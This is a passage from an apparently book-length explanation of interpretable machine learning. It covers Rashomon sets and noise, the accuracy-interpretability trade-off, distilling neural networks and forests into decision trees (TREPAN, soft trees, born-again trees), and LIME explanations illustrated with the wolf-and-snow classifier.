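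### Why noise helps simple models

The Duke team's online tool showed users the five past applicants most similar to a new one. In one example, the model had predicted default for all five, but one of them had kept up with the payments. This outcome is noise because whatever made that person different, perhaps a new job or help from a relative, was not in the records.

Noise makes it harder to tell good models apart. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of people and another about 12%. If chance events then flip each person's outcome with a probability of 20%, the first model's error rate rises to 26% and the second's to 27.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. With 2,000 cases, the standard error of each rate also grows from about 0.7 points to about 1.

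*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on this with a four-step argument. The first step is that noise increases the variance of a model's mistakes. If a model's error rate is L, the variance of its mistakes is L(1 − L), which is highest when L is one half. Random flips move any error rate below one half closer to one half, so the variance rises. In the example, the first model's variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The main proof assumes that every outcome is equally likely to flip, but the paper also proves similar results for noise that affects some groups more than others.

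The second step is that higher variance makes training results less reliable. For every model in the Rashomon set based on true error, with high probability,

true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) ln(|R| / δ) + √((2σ² / n) ln(|R| / δ))

where |R| is the number of models in that set, σ² is the largest variance among them, n is the number of training cases and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value when the variance is known, and applies it to every model in the set at once. More noise raises σ² and loosens the limit. A looser limit doesn't have to mean a larger gap, but the gap did grow when the researchers added noise to four real datasets.

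In the third step, an analyst notices the gap by testing on held-out cases and switches to simpler models. When the researchers simulated this with decision trees, the best depth fell as noise increased.

The last step is that the Rashomon ratio is larger in simpler classes. The researchers proved this for complete decision trees with yes-or-no features, under two main assumptions. Each leaf (final verdict) of a good tree must classify clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and some features must be so uninformative that no tree using only them is good. Adding a level of questions then creates many more bad trees than good ones, because there are more places to ask a useless question or give the wrong verdict. The ratio fell as depth increased in all 14 datasets on which they counted trees.

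The analyst's test in the third step shows that a simple model is accurate. The ratio in the fourth step can't show this, because it compares models only with the best one in their own class. A class whose only model is terrible has a ratio of 100%. The simpler class that the analyst chooses may also not be readable. When the researchers repeated the simulation with boosted trees, more noise led to fewer trees, but the result still combined many trees.

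Even without the analyst, noise leaves more room for good models to differ. Semenova, Chen and colleagues measured how often two of them disagree, averaged over all the distinct sets of predictions that good models make on the training cases. This average can be no higher than

2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ

where L is now the best model's training error. With L at 27% and θ at 1%, as in the loan example, the limit is 42% of cases. With L at 1%, it is only 6%, because models that are almost always right must nearly always agree. This is only an upper limit, so it does not show that good models will differ much on noisy data. In experiments on 12 datasets, adding noise did usually increase both the disagreement and the number of good trees. On the FICO data the disagreement stayed about the same, probably because those data were already very noisy.

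When several models are equally accurate, a lender may find a readable one among them. But one model can refuse an applicant whom another would approve, and the lender's choice between them may be arbitrary.

The argument also depends on the amount of data. The second step divides by n inside the square root, so 100 times as many borrowers make the square root ten times smaller if everything else stays the same. A bank with a million records may have enough data to train a complex model reliably even though each outcome is hard to predict.

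In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), an interview from August 2026, Rudin says that data on loans, crime and many health problems are too noisy to "support that level of complexity". She also says her group has shown why simple models perform as well as complex ones "under very general conditions" when there is noise. This second claim goes further than the 2023 paper, which describes the link between noise and large Rashomon sets as supported mostly by experiments.

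She also argues in the interview that people can find errors more easily with simple models, an advantage that doesn't depend on noise. She once used a black box to decide which parts of New York's power grid to repair, and its suggestions made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could read them and point out errors in the models and in the data, some of which was from the 1880s. The simple models ended up more accurate than the black boxes. Benchmarks that use the same finished dataset for every method don't measure this advantage.

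### When a readable model costs accuracy

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out when to expect this. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that, without looking at the training data, somebody has marked some of the available models as interpretable, and that the learner must choose one of those.

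A trained model's error has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from having limited data. Restricting the class to interpretable models can never reduce the approximation error, because the best model in the smaller class was already available in the larger one. It can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that happen to fit chance patterns in the data. The restriction makes the trained model less accurate if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls.

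Suppose the best possible model is wrong 20% of the time and the best readable one 24%. The table shows what might happen with a small dataset and with one 100 times as large, if the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

| Data | Models allowed | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Small | Readable only | 24% | 2% | 26% |
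| 100 times larger | Any | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 100 times larger | Readable only | 24% | 0.2% | 24.2% |

Requiring a readable model improves accuracy by two points when there is little data but lowers it by 3.4 points when there is a lot. So people who report a trade-off between readability and accuracy and people who find none may both be right about their own data.

Readable models compare less well with complex ones on problems with little noise. If some complex model makes almost no mistakes, the estimation error for the complex class can shrink in proportion to C / n instead of √(C / n), where C measures the flexibility of the class and n is the number of training cases. Suppose C is 100 for the complex class and 25 for the readable class, and there are 10,000 training cases. If only the complex class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error will be about 1%, ignoring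 constants, while that of the readable class will be about 5%. Both parts of the error are then smaller for the complex class. This is consistent with the large margin by which Breiman's forest outperformed a single tree at recognising letters.

A good readable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "refuse if A and B, or if C and D, or if E and F". Even when such a rule fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can find one in a reasonable time in every case, unless a widely doubted conjecture (RP = NP) is true. But any such rule can be rewritten as a list of conditions that must all hold, each with three parts, such as "A or C or E". With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 64,000 possible conditions of this kind. An algorithm can quickly find a list that fits, though it needs more training cases. Someone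 with limited computing time may therefore have to choose between a readable rule that makes mistakes and an accurate list that may be too long for anyone to follow. This result concerns the worst case, however, and CORELS did not run into this problem with the Broward County data.

Noise doesn't guarantee that a simple model will do well, either. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten unrelated yes-or-no features are true, where each is true half the time and 10% of the outcomes are flipped at random. A large enough model can be right 90% of the time. A sum of ten single-feature curves can be right only about 60% of the time, and a decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to reach 90%. Yet a person can state the rule in one sentence, and if a developer thought to add "the count is odd" as a feature, the tree would need only one question to reach 90%.

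For raw images and text, nobody knows how to write most of the useful features by hand. A rule about one pixel's brightness can recognise a chair only if the chair is always in the same place in the image. Semenova, Rudin and Parr warn that the decision trees they used to estimate the Rashomon ratio may not suit image data. Most of the evidence for their argument comes from tables, where people had already chosen meaningful features.

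Even on tabular data, readable models are sometimes less accurate than complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 prediction tasks from drug research, in which random forests beat the main readable method by an average of just under 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC. That AUC gap is about seven times the lead that Caruana's additive model had over logistic regression on the pneumonia data, though the paper calls the random forests' advantage modest.

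### Listing every good tree

The Rashomon set was at first mainly theoretical, because nobody could list its members. Even with 20 yes-or-no features and four levels of questions, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees. For many datasets, recent programs can list all or nearly all of the good trees without checking every possible one. A lender can then look through the list for a tree that avoids a feature it distrusts or treats two groups more equally.

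Until recently, someone had to reduce quantities such as income to a few cut-off points before running these programs. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first exact method that can use every possible cut-off. It scores each tree by counting its mistakes and adding a penalty for each leaf, and it lists every tree whose score is within a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 75, and the best tree that first splits applicants at an income of $50,000 scores 85. If moving the split to $51,000 puts eight applicants on the other side, it can correct at most eight mistakes. The score would still be at least 77, so the program skips that split. Moving the split to $52,000 affects 12 applicants and could lower the score to 73, so the program has to check it. This is still too slow on some datasets, so the paper also provides a faster version that finds nearly all the good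 trees.

They also found that using only a few cut-offs can miss many good trees and even some important features. Rudin points out in the Scallan interview that a feature may be important in one good model and unnecessary in another. With the whole set of good models, a researcher can see which features all of them need, which only some use and which none need.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) shows how misleading a single tree can be about which features matter. The study ranked features by how much worse the good trees became without each one, then compared the ranking from at least 10,000 good trees with those from the best tree alone and the best 100. The table gives the agreement between rankings on four of the datasets, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (reverse order).

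| Dataset | Best tree alone | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Banknote | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

On the last two datasets, the best tree alone was almost useless for working out how the larger group of good trees ranked the features, but looking at 100 trees helped a great deal.

Correlated features are one cause of such differences. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 nearly optimal linear models for artificial data with 1,000 features. Features 599 and 600 were almost interchangeable, so someone who saw only one model might conclude that one feature mattered and the other did not. A doctor could be misled in the same way by how the pneumonia model divided an effect between asthma and wheezing.

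A feature that every good model needs may not cause the outcome. If the data leave out an important cause, such as whether a borrower has lost a job, all the good models may rely on the same substitute for it. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes itself as the first work to measure the importance of features while allowing for both many good models and causes missing from the data.

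Programs can list whole Rashomon sets only for fairly simple kinds of model, such as trees and rule lists. For more complex models, *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) explains that researchers can only train a sample of good ones, for example on different random selections of the data. A lender can therefore get a complete list of good trees, but still has to train a neural network to find out whether it would predict defaults better.

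## Handwritten digits: decision trees trained to copy a network

Sometimes a neural network predicts clearly better than any readable model anyone has managed to train on the same data. Its owner can still try to convert it into a readable model. Decision trees are a common choice because a tree makes each prediction through a short series of questions.

Craven and Shavlik (1995) described TREPAN, an early program for this, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle, which returns an answer for any input, and builds a tree that gives the same answers as often as possible. It doesn't use the network's weights.

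### Building a tree from a network's answers

Programs that grow decision trees from real outcomes have less data to work with at each further split. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients. Four levels of questions can divide them into 16 branches averaging fewer than 20 patients each, which is little evidence for choosing the next question. TREPAN can generate as many artificial patient records as it needs, because the network can label them.

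The program first replaces the real outcome of every training case with the network's answer. The tree starts as a single leaf and grows as follows:

1. Choose the leaf where another question could improve fidelity most. The score for each leaf is the share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity there). A leaf that receives 40% of cases and has 90% fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and has 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so it comes first.
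2. Gather at least 1,000 cases for that leaf. If too few training cases reach it, invent more by drawing a random value for each feature, following how often each value occurs in the training data. The invented cases must satisfy the conditions on the path to the leaf. The network then labels them.
3. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's classes, and try to extend it into an m-of-n test, which a case passes if at least m of n conditions hold.
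4. Split the leaf in two. Use more invented cases to check each new leaf, and close it if the network almost certainly gives at least 95% of the cases there the same answer.
5. Stop when every leaf is closed or the tree has 15 questions.

A bank's m-of-n test might check whether an applicant meets at least two of three conditions: debt above half of income, more than one late payment, and income below $30,000. An ordinary tree needs five questions to express this test. Such tests suit neural networks because a hidden unit also adds up evidence from several features.

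The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees from the real outcomes. The four tasks are detecting heart disease, recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting which party a member of Congress belongs to from 15 votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions (TREPAN / C4.5) |
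|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 12 / 18 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9 / 11 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10 / 155 |
| Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11 / 20 |

On every task, the tree that copied the network was more accurate than the tree that learned from the real outcomes, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. The protein result is the most impressive, because TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155. TREPAN's questions are longer because each can combine several conditions, but its protein tree still had only 36 conditions in total. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had more conditions than C4.5's, with about twice as many on promoters and slightly more on the other two.

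The promoter tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of sequences but classified 87.6% correctly. There are only two possible answers, so when the models disagree, one of them is right. The figures therefore imply that, across the 468 sequences, the tree fixed about 26 of the network's errors and added about 40 new ones. A biologist who used the tree to learn how the network classifies sequences would be wrong about the network's answer for one sequence in seven.

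These networks were also small, with at most 40 hidden units each. The procedure for choosing that number could choose zero, which makes a network linear. Craven and Shavlik accepted that some networks might need very large trees. Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature of its invented cases separately, so a bank that used it might get a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The tree could then use some of its 15 questions to sort applicants who could not exist.

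### Learning from graded outputs

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) copied models for a different reason, to make them smaller and faster. The most accurate models were often ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, but these were too big and slow for devices such as hearing aids. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the ensembles' outputs, usually without a significant loss in performance. These networks had 1,000 times fewer weights than the ensembles. Training one model on another's outputs instead of the original labels is now called distillation.

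A small model can learn better from a large model than from the data. Shallow networks trained to copy deep ones have become as accurate as some deep networks, although the same shallow networks did worse when trained on the original labels. In those cases, the deep network helped find the pattern, but a shallow one was enough to express it. So a small model that is clearly less accurate than a large one may be able to catch up if it is trained to copy the large one.

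One reason is that a network outputs a probability for each digit, while the label on an image gives only the correct digit. A network might assign a handwritten 3 a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 9% chance of being an 8. A model trained on these probabilities learns that the image is close to the border with 8 and far from the border with 1. In loan data, a label records what happened to one borrower, which depends partly on luck, while a network's estimate of a 30% risk draws on many similar borrowers. A network can also label any number of unlabelled images.

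### A soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, applied distillation to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A question about one pixel reveals little about a digit, so every question in their tree weighs all 784:

p = σ(β(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

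Here p is the probability of taking the right-hand branch, the x's are the brightness of the pixels, and b is a constant. The w's are the weights for that question, which together form its filter. A larger β pushes p closer to 0 or 1. If the weighted sum plus b is 2, an image goes right with a probability of 88% when β is 1 and 99.8% when β is 3.

Each leaf holds ten fixed probabilities, one for each digit. The program calculates the probability of reaching a leaf by multiplying the probabilities of the branches on the way. If an image has a 90% probability of going right at the first filter and then an 80% probability of going left, it has a 72% probability of reaching that leaf. The tree's answer is the most likely digit at the leaf with the highest probability, and the explanation is the list of filters on the path there, with the branch taken at each. Averaging the predictions of all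 the leaves made the tree marginally more accurate, but every explanation would then have included every filter in the tree, so Frosst and Hinton used the single path.

Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together to reduce this quantity for each image:

loss = −Σ (probability of reaching the leaf) × Σ Tₖ log Qₖ

The first sum runs over the leaves and the second over the ten digits. Qₖ is the leaf's probability for digit k, and Tₖ is the target, which blends the true label with the network's output. The paper's printed formula has an extra logarithm that would be undefined here, so this version follows the paper's description in words. Some questions tended to get stuck sending nearly every image the same way, so the researchers added a penalty for uneven splits. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree, because an uneven split may be appropriate when a question separates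 only two digits.

They also tried predicting the result of a Connect 4 game from a board position and recognising capital letters from a list of measurements. For letters, the tree copied an ensemble of several networks instead of a single one. The trees had eight levels of questions for digits and Connect 4, and nine for letters.

| Task | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with network's outputs | Network |
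|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On the 10,000 test digits, the tree made 555 mistakes when trained on the labels alone and 324 when also trained on the network's outputs. The network made 79. Distillation removed about 40% of the tree's mistakes, but the tree still made four times as many as the network. On letters, distillation closed only a sixth of the gap between the tree and the network.

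The paper reports accuracy but not fidelity. Since one model gets 324 digits wrong and the other 79, they disagree on between 245 and 403 digits, which puts the tree's fidelity between 96.0% and 97.6%. The disagreements would matter if the tree were meant to explain the network, but Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network. This avoids Rudin's objection to surrogates, because the tree's reasons are then the real reasons for the decisions. The tree is about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the network.

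### Whether anyone can read 784 weights

Frosst and Hinton display each filter as a picture, with one dot for each weight. In a tree with four levels, one of the last filters only has to distinguish 3s from 8s. It detects ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed, which is easy to understand. The first filter in the Connect 4 tree separates positions with pieces at the edges of the board from positions with pieces in the centre, which suggests that the two kinds of game develop differently.

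Other filters are harder to read. The first filter in the digit tree has to divide ten digits into two groups, so it mixes strokes from several of them. The published picture shows a tree with four levels and 15 filters, but the tree that reached 96.76% accuracy had eight levels, 255 filters and about 200,000 weights. Classifying one image with it uses eight filters, or 6,272 weights, which is too many to check by hand. In Lipton's terms, the tree is therefore not simulatable, though it is decomposable because each weight belongs to one pixel.

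The apartment experiments, in which people struggled with eight weights, may not be a good guide here, because people can take in hundreds of weights at a glance when the weights are shown as a picture. Frosst and Hinton did not test this with people.

They argue that the tree is easier to understand because every question refers directly to the image. In a deep network, later units combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the effect of any unit depends on the others in its layer. A reader of the tree can understand the question about 3s and 8s without understanding any other filter. But this restriction also makes the tree less accurate. A network can detect a curved stroke once and use it to recognise several digits, while each branch of the tree has to learn about that stroke separately, from fewer images. With 60,000 training images and 256 leaves, there are only about 230 images per leaf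 on average.

The filters also depend on the digits being centered in the image, so this sort of tree would probably do much worse on ordinary photographs.

### What a small tree cannot copy

Suppose a network has learned parity, the odd-or-even rule from the loan section, and outputs yes when an odd number of ten features are true. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. If the path to a leaf skips a feature, say the seventh, changing that feature reverses the right answer but leaves the case in the same leaf. If all combinations of features are equally common, half the cases in that leaf are therefore odd and half are even, so either answer is right half the time.

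A perfect tree must therefore test all ten features on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A tree that omits even one feature does no better than chance. A tree with 100 leaves can be right at most 55% of the time.

A network needs only ten hidden units of the kind in the little loan model. If "count" is the number of true features, the units are:

unit 1 = count

unit 2 = count − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

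and so on, up to unit 10 = count − 9 (or 0, if that is negative)

score = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 + 2 × unit 3 − 2 × unit 4 + … − 2 × unit 10

With three true features, the first three units output 3, 2 and 1 and the rest output 0, so the score is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With four, the score is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. The score is always 1 for an odd number of true features and 0 for an even number.

So a poor tree surrogate doesn't prove that a network has learned something people cannot understand, since anyone can understand "the count is odd". A tree may be the wrong form of surrogate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point to decision diagrams, which resemble trees but allow separate branches to rejoin. A diagram for ten-feature parity needs only 19 questions, because after each answer it has to track only whether the count so far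 is odd or even.

A soft tree could also do this with 11 leaves, one for each possible count, since its filters can add up the features. TREPAN would fail, even though its m-of-n tests can express "at least five of these ten", because it begins each test with the best single question, and here no single question helps. It also doesn't use a feature in more than one m-of-n test on the same path.

### Copies of random forests

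Random forests are useful for comparing surrogates because their predictions already come from trees. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets. Some methods trained a new tree or set of rules on the forest's predictions, while others took trees or rules from the forest itself.

No method was best at everything. SLIM, which grows a tree and puts a small linear formula in each leaf, was closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 real datasets where the task was to predict a quantity. On the 39 real datasets where the task was to choose a category, inTrees had the best average rank for similarity to the forest. This method collects rules from the forest's trees, simplifies them and arranges the best ones in a list.

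In one simulation, a small version of parity, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was true, and the other 18 features were irrelevant. RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules, matched the forest's predictions best but used quite different features from the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching predictions is not enough to justify reading a surrogate's decisions as the forest's own.

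However, a surrogate that uses the same features as the forest may not be what a reader wants. The method that selects the most typical tree in the forest came closest to the forest's use of features, but it included most of the irrelevant ones. inTrees used only the two relevant features. inTrees is the better choice here for someone who wants to know how the outcome arises, but an auditor needs to know that the forest relies partly on noise.

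The study also shows that learning from a model doesn't always beat learning from the data. In another simulation, the task was to name a digit from the seven segments of a digital display, each of which had a 10% chance of being wrong. An ordinary tree trained on the forest's predictions did better than one trained on the true digits. When the researchers added 17 irrelevant features, the tree trained on the true digits did better.

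These comparisons have limits. Most of the trees had at most ten leaves, because each leaf had to contain at least 10% of the training cases. The researchers restricted the forests in a similar way, which probably made the forests easier to copy. The main results also only rank the 12 surrogates by how closely they matched the forest, and even the closest may not match it well enough to be trusted.

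### Exact copies

A single tree can sometimes copy a forest exactly. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) looked for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input. The cut-offs in the forest's trees divide the inputs into boxes, and the forest's answer is the same everywhere inside a box. With ten features and five cut-offs for each, there are 6¹⁰ boxes, or about 60 million.

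The search works on rectangular groups of boxes. If the forest gives the same answer throughout a group, the tree needs no more questions there. Otherwise, the search tries each cut-off, finds the best tree for each of the two parts, and keeps the cut-off that needs the fewest levels. It stores the results to avoid solving the same group twice, and it uses bounds to skip many groups, much as CORELS does with rule lists. For many real datasets, the search found a tree that matches the forest and proved that no smaller tree does.

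In the worst case, the tree needs as many levels as all the forest's trees put together. Ten trees with three levels each could require 30 levels, though the trees in the experiments were usually much shallower. Exactness can also make a tree harder to read. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that born-again trees contain many regions that do not help to classify real cases. A tree that matches the forest everywhere has to match it even for impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

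Vidal and Ferry describe two compromises. One requires a perfect match only for plausible inputs. The other, from 2025, removes trees from the forest and reweights the rest. A program searches for an input on which the smaller forest and the original disagree, adjusts the weights to correct the disagreement, and repeats this until no such input exists. The smaller forest then provably makes the same predictions as the original, but it is still a forest rather than a single tree.

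Vidal and colleagues say that it is typically not possible to make an exact copy of a neural network. Many networks can be divided exactly into linear pieces, but this does not produce a small tree of simple questions.

### Why the search can be so hard

Vidal and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest exact tree for a forest is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard, because the two could disagree in just one of the millions of boxes.

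Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that finding the smallest possible tree is still NP-hard when the program can query the model on any input, as TREPAN does. This holds even if the tree may make some mistakes, as long as the permitted share is small enough.

The proof uses an older NP-hard problem. Given some points with lines between them, the problem is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line. Koch and colleagues turn this into a function with one yes-or-no feature for each point. The function returns yes only when exactly two features are true and a line joins their points. If a few points touch every line, a tree can test their features first. When all of those are false, no line can have true features at both ends, so the tree can return no without testing the rest. If many points are needed, any tree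 has to be larger. A program that always found the smallest tree could therefore be used to work out roughly how many points are needed, which is itself NP-hard.

The difference in size is too small to detect at first, so the researchers build a larger version of the function to magnify the difference. They then find a small set of inputs on which no small tree can match the function, and extend the argument to trees that make some mistakes.

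The problem stays NP-hard even if the program gets a full description of the function, and even if that description is itself a decision tree. So the difficulty doesn't come from the opacity of neural networks. A follow-up, *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024), extends the result to programs that are allowed to return a tree several times larger than necessary.

These proofs concern the worst case and use artificial functions. They show that no program can be relied on to find a small, readable copy of a network quickly from the network's outputs, unless that widely held belief about NP-hard problems is wrong. They do not show that any particular network lacks such a copy. A much faster method exists when all combinations of features are equally likely, and TREPAN avoids the difficulty by settling for a tree that may not be the smallest.

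### Finding a tree inside the network

TREPAN and the forest surrogates trained on predictions use only a model's answers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) shows that looking at a network's hidden units can make the search much faster, under two assumptions. First, the network has learned something that a small tree could express. Second, for each path from the top of that tree, some weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs equals 1 when a case meets all the conditions on the path and 0 when it doesn't. For a bank, one path might be "more than one late payment, and debt above half of income".

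The algorithm starts with paths made of a single condition. For each one, it trains a linear model, called a probe, to predict from the hidden units whether the condition holds. If the probe succeeds, the algorithm keeps the path and extends it with every possible second condition. Otherwise, it drops the path and all its extensions. The number of paths stays manageable because a network of limited size can represent only a limited number of them in a form that a linear probe can detect. The algorithm then assembles the paths it has kept into the tree that best matches the network.

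Boix-Adserà tested this on networks that had learned random trees with 100 yes-or-no features. For trees with two, three or four levels of questions, the algorithm recovered trees that matched the networks on essentially all inputs, provided it kept enough candidates at each stage. With five levels and 1,000 candidates per stage, four of the five recovered trees matched and the fifth agreed with its network on 97% of inputs. This took about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search would have needed. With ten candidates per stage, agreement fell to 69–81%.

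He also proves that a shortage of data is not the main obstacle. If a perfect copy is always possible for a given kind of model, the number of cases needed to find a good one is proportional to

log(1 / δ) / ε

where ε is the permitted share of disagreements and δ is the chance of failure. With both at 1%, this comes to about 460 cases, ignoring constants, and nobody has to label them because the network can. The theorem says nothing about how long the search would take.

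A small tree existed in the experiments because Boix-Adserà had trained the networks to imitate one. A network that reads handwriting may not contain anything similar, and he acknowledges that networks often learn functions that no small tree can express. He hopes the same approach will work for other readable forms that are closer to what networks compute.

His paper also suggests a way to compare the interpretability of different kinds of model. If a program can quickly convert every model of one kind into an equivalent model of another, the first kind should count as at least as interpretable as the second. By this standard, a network that meets his two assumptions is as interpretable as a decision tree, even if nobody can make sense of its weights directly. But the conversion requires access to the hidden units, so someone auditing a secret model from its outputs alone couldn't use it.

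## Wolves and insurance bills: linear models fitted to a network

A surrogate can also be a weighted sum, like the bank's first loan score. But no single weight describes the effect of debt in a neural network, so a linear description must apply only near one case, be inexact, or use a separate formula for each piece of the network.

### Explaining one prediction with LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), a method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning it works on any kind of model, because it needs only the model's outputs.

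Suppose a classifier has labelled a photo "wolf". LIME divides the photo into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with some patches greyed out at random. It runs the classifier on each copy to get the probability of "wolf", then fits a linear model to these probabilities. The model has one feature per patch, equal to 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. A large positive weight means that showing the patch raises the probability of "wolf". For a text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

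Copies that are close to the original count for more. LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the classifier, x is the original photo, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in the copy. D is the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ determines how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model with more than K non-zero weights, so the explanation never lists more than K patches or words. Finding the best K patches or words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with a standard approximation and then fits their weights.

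The researchers tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any one case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those features.

LIME also exposed a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, did worse on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the first version, but members of the public who saw LIME's explanations were good at picking the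 one that did better on the web pages.

### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known test of LIME used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained badly. They chose 20 photos of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The neural network Inception turned each photo into a list of numbers, and they trained a logistic regression on those numbers to tell wolves from huskies. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

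The participants, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

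| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students notice the snow, but the evidence about trust is weaker. No comparison group looked at the photos a second time without explanations, and nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so we can't tell whether LIME helps people distinguish good classifiers from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious. The newsgroup experiment is better here because people had to choose between two classifiers.

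A model's reliance on snow is also easy for LIME to reveal, because snow occupies particular patches of a photo. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". Greying out patches can't reveal this rule, because the whole photo is sepia.

### How close is close enough?

The two-unit loan network shows how much the width σ matters. Take the applicant who earns $60,000 and has paid late once, and vary only the debt, which is really $20,000:

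| Debt | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 8 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −10 |

If σ is so small that only debts between $15,000 and $25,000 count, the best straight line falls by 3 points for every $10,000. If σ is so large that all five debts in the table count equally, it falls by 4.4 points. Each line is the best fit to its own samples, but the score will fall by 5 points if the applicant borrows another $10,000.

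No single width is right for every purpose, so whoever runs LIME has to choose one, which gives a lender another way to pick the explanation that suits it.

The samples are also random. If LIME drew only the first three debts in the table, the line would fall by 3 points per $10,000, and with only the last three it would fall by 6. Real runs use far more samples, which reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *φ-Table* that such explanations are estimates, which can change with the random draws and the settings. More samples also take more time. Explaining one prediction of a forest with 1,000 trees took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from Inception took about ten minutes.

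LIME can at least measure how well the line matches the model on the sampled copies. If the model bends sharply even close to the case, no line will match it well, and a careful user will see the poor fit in that measurement.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

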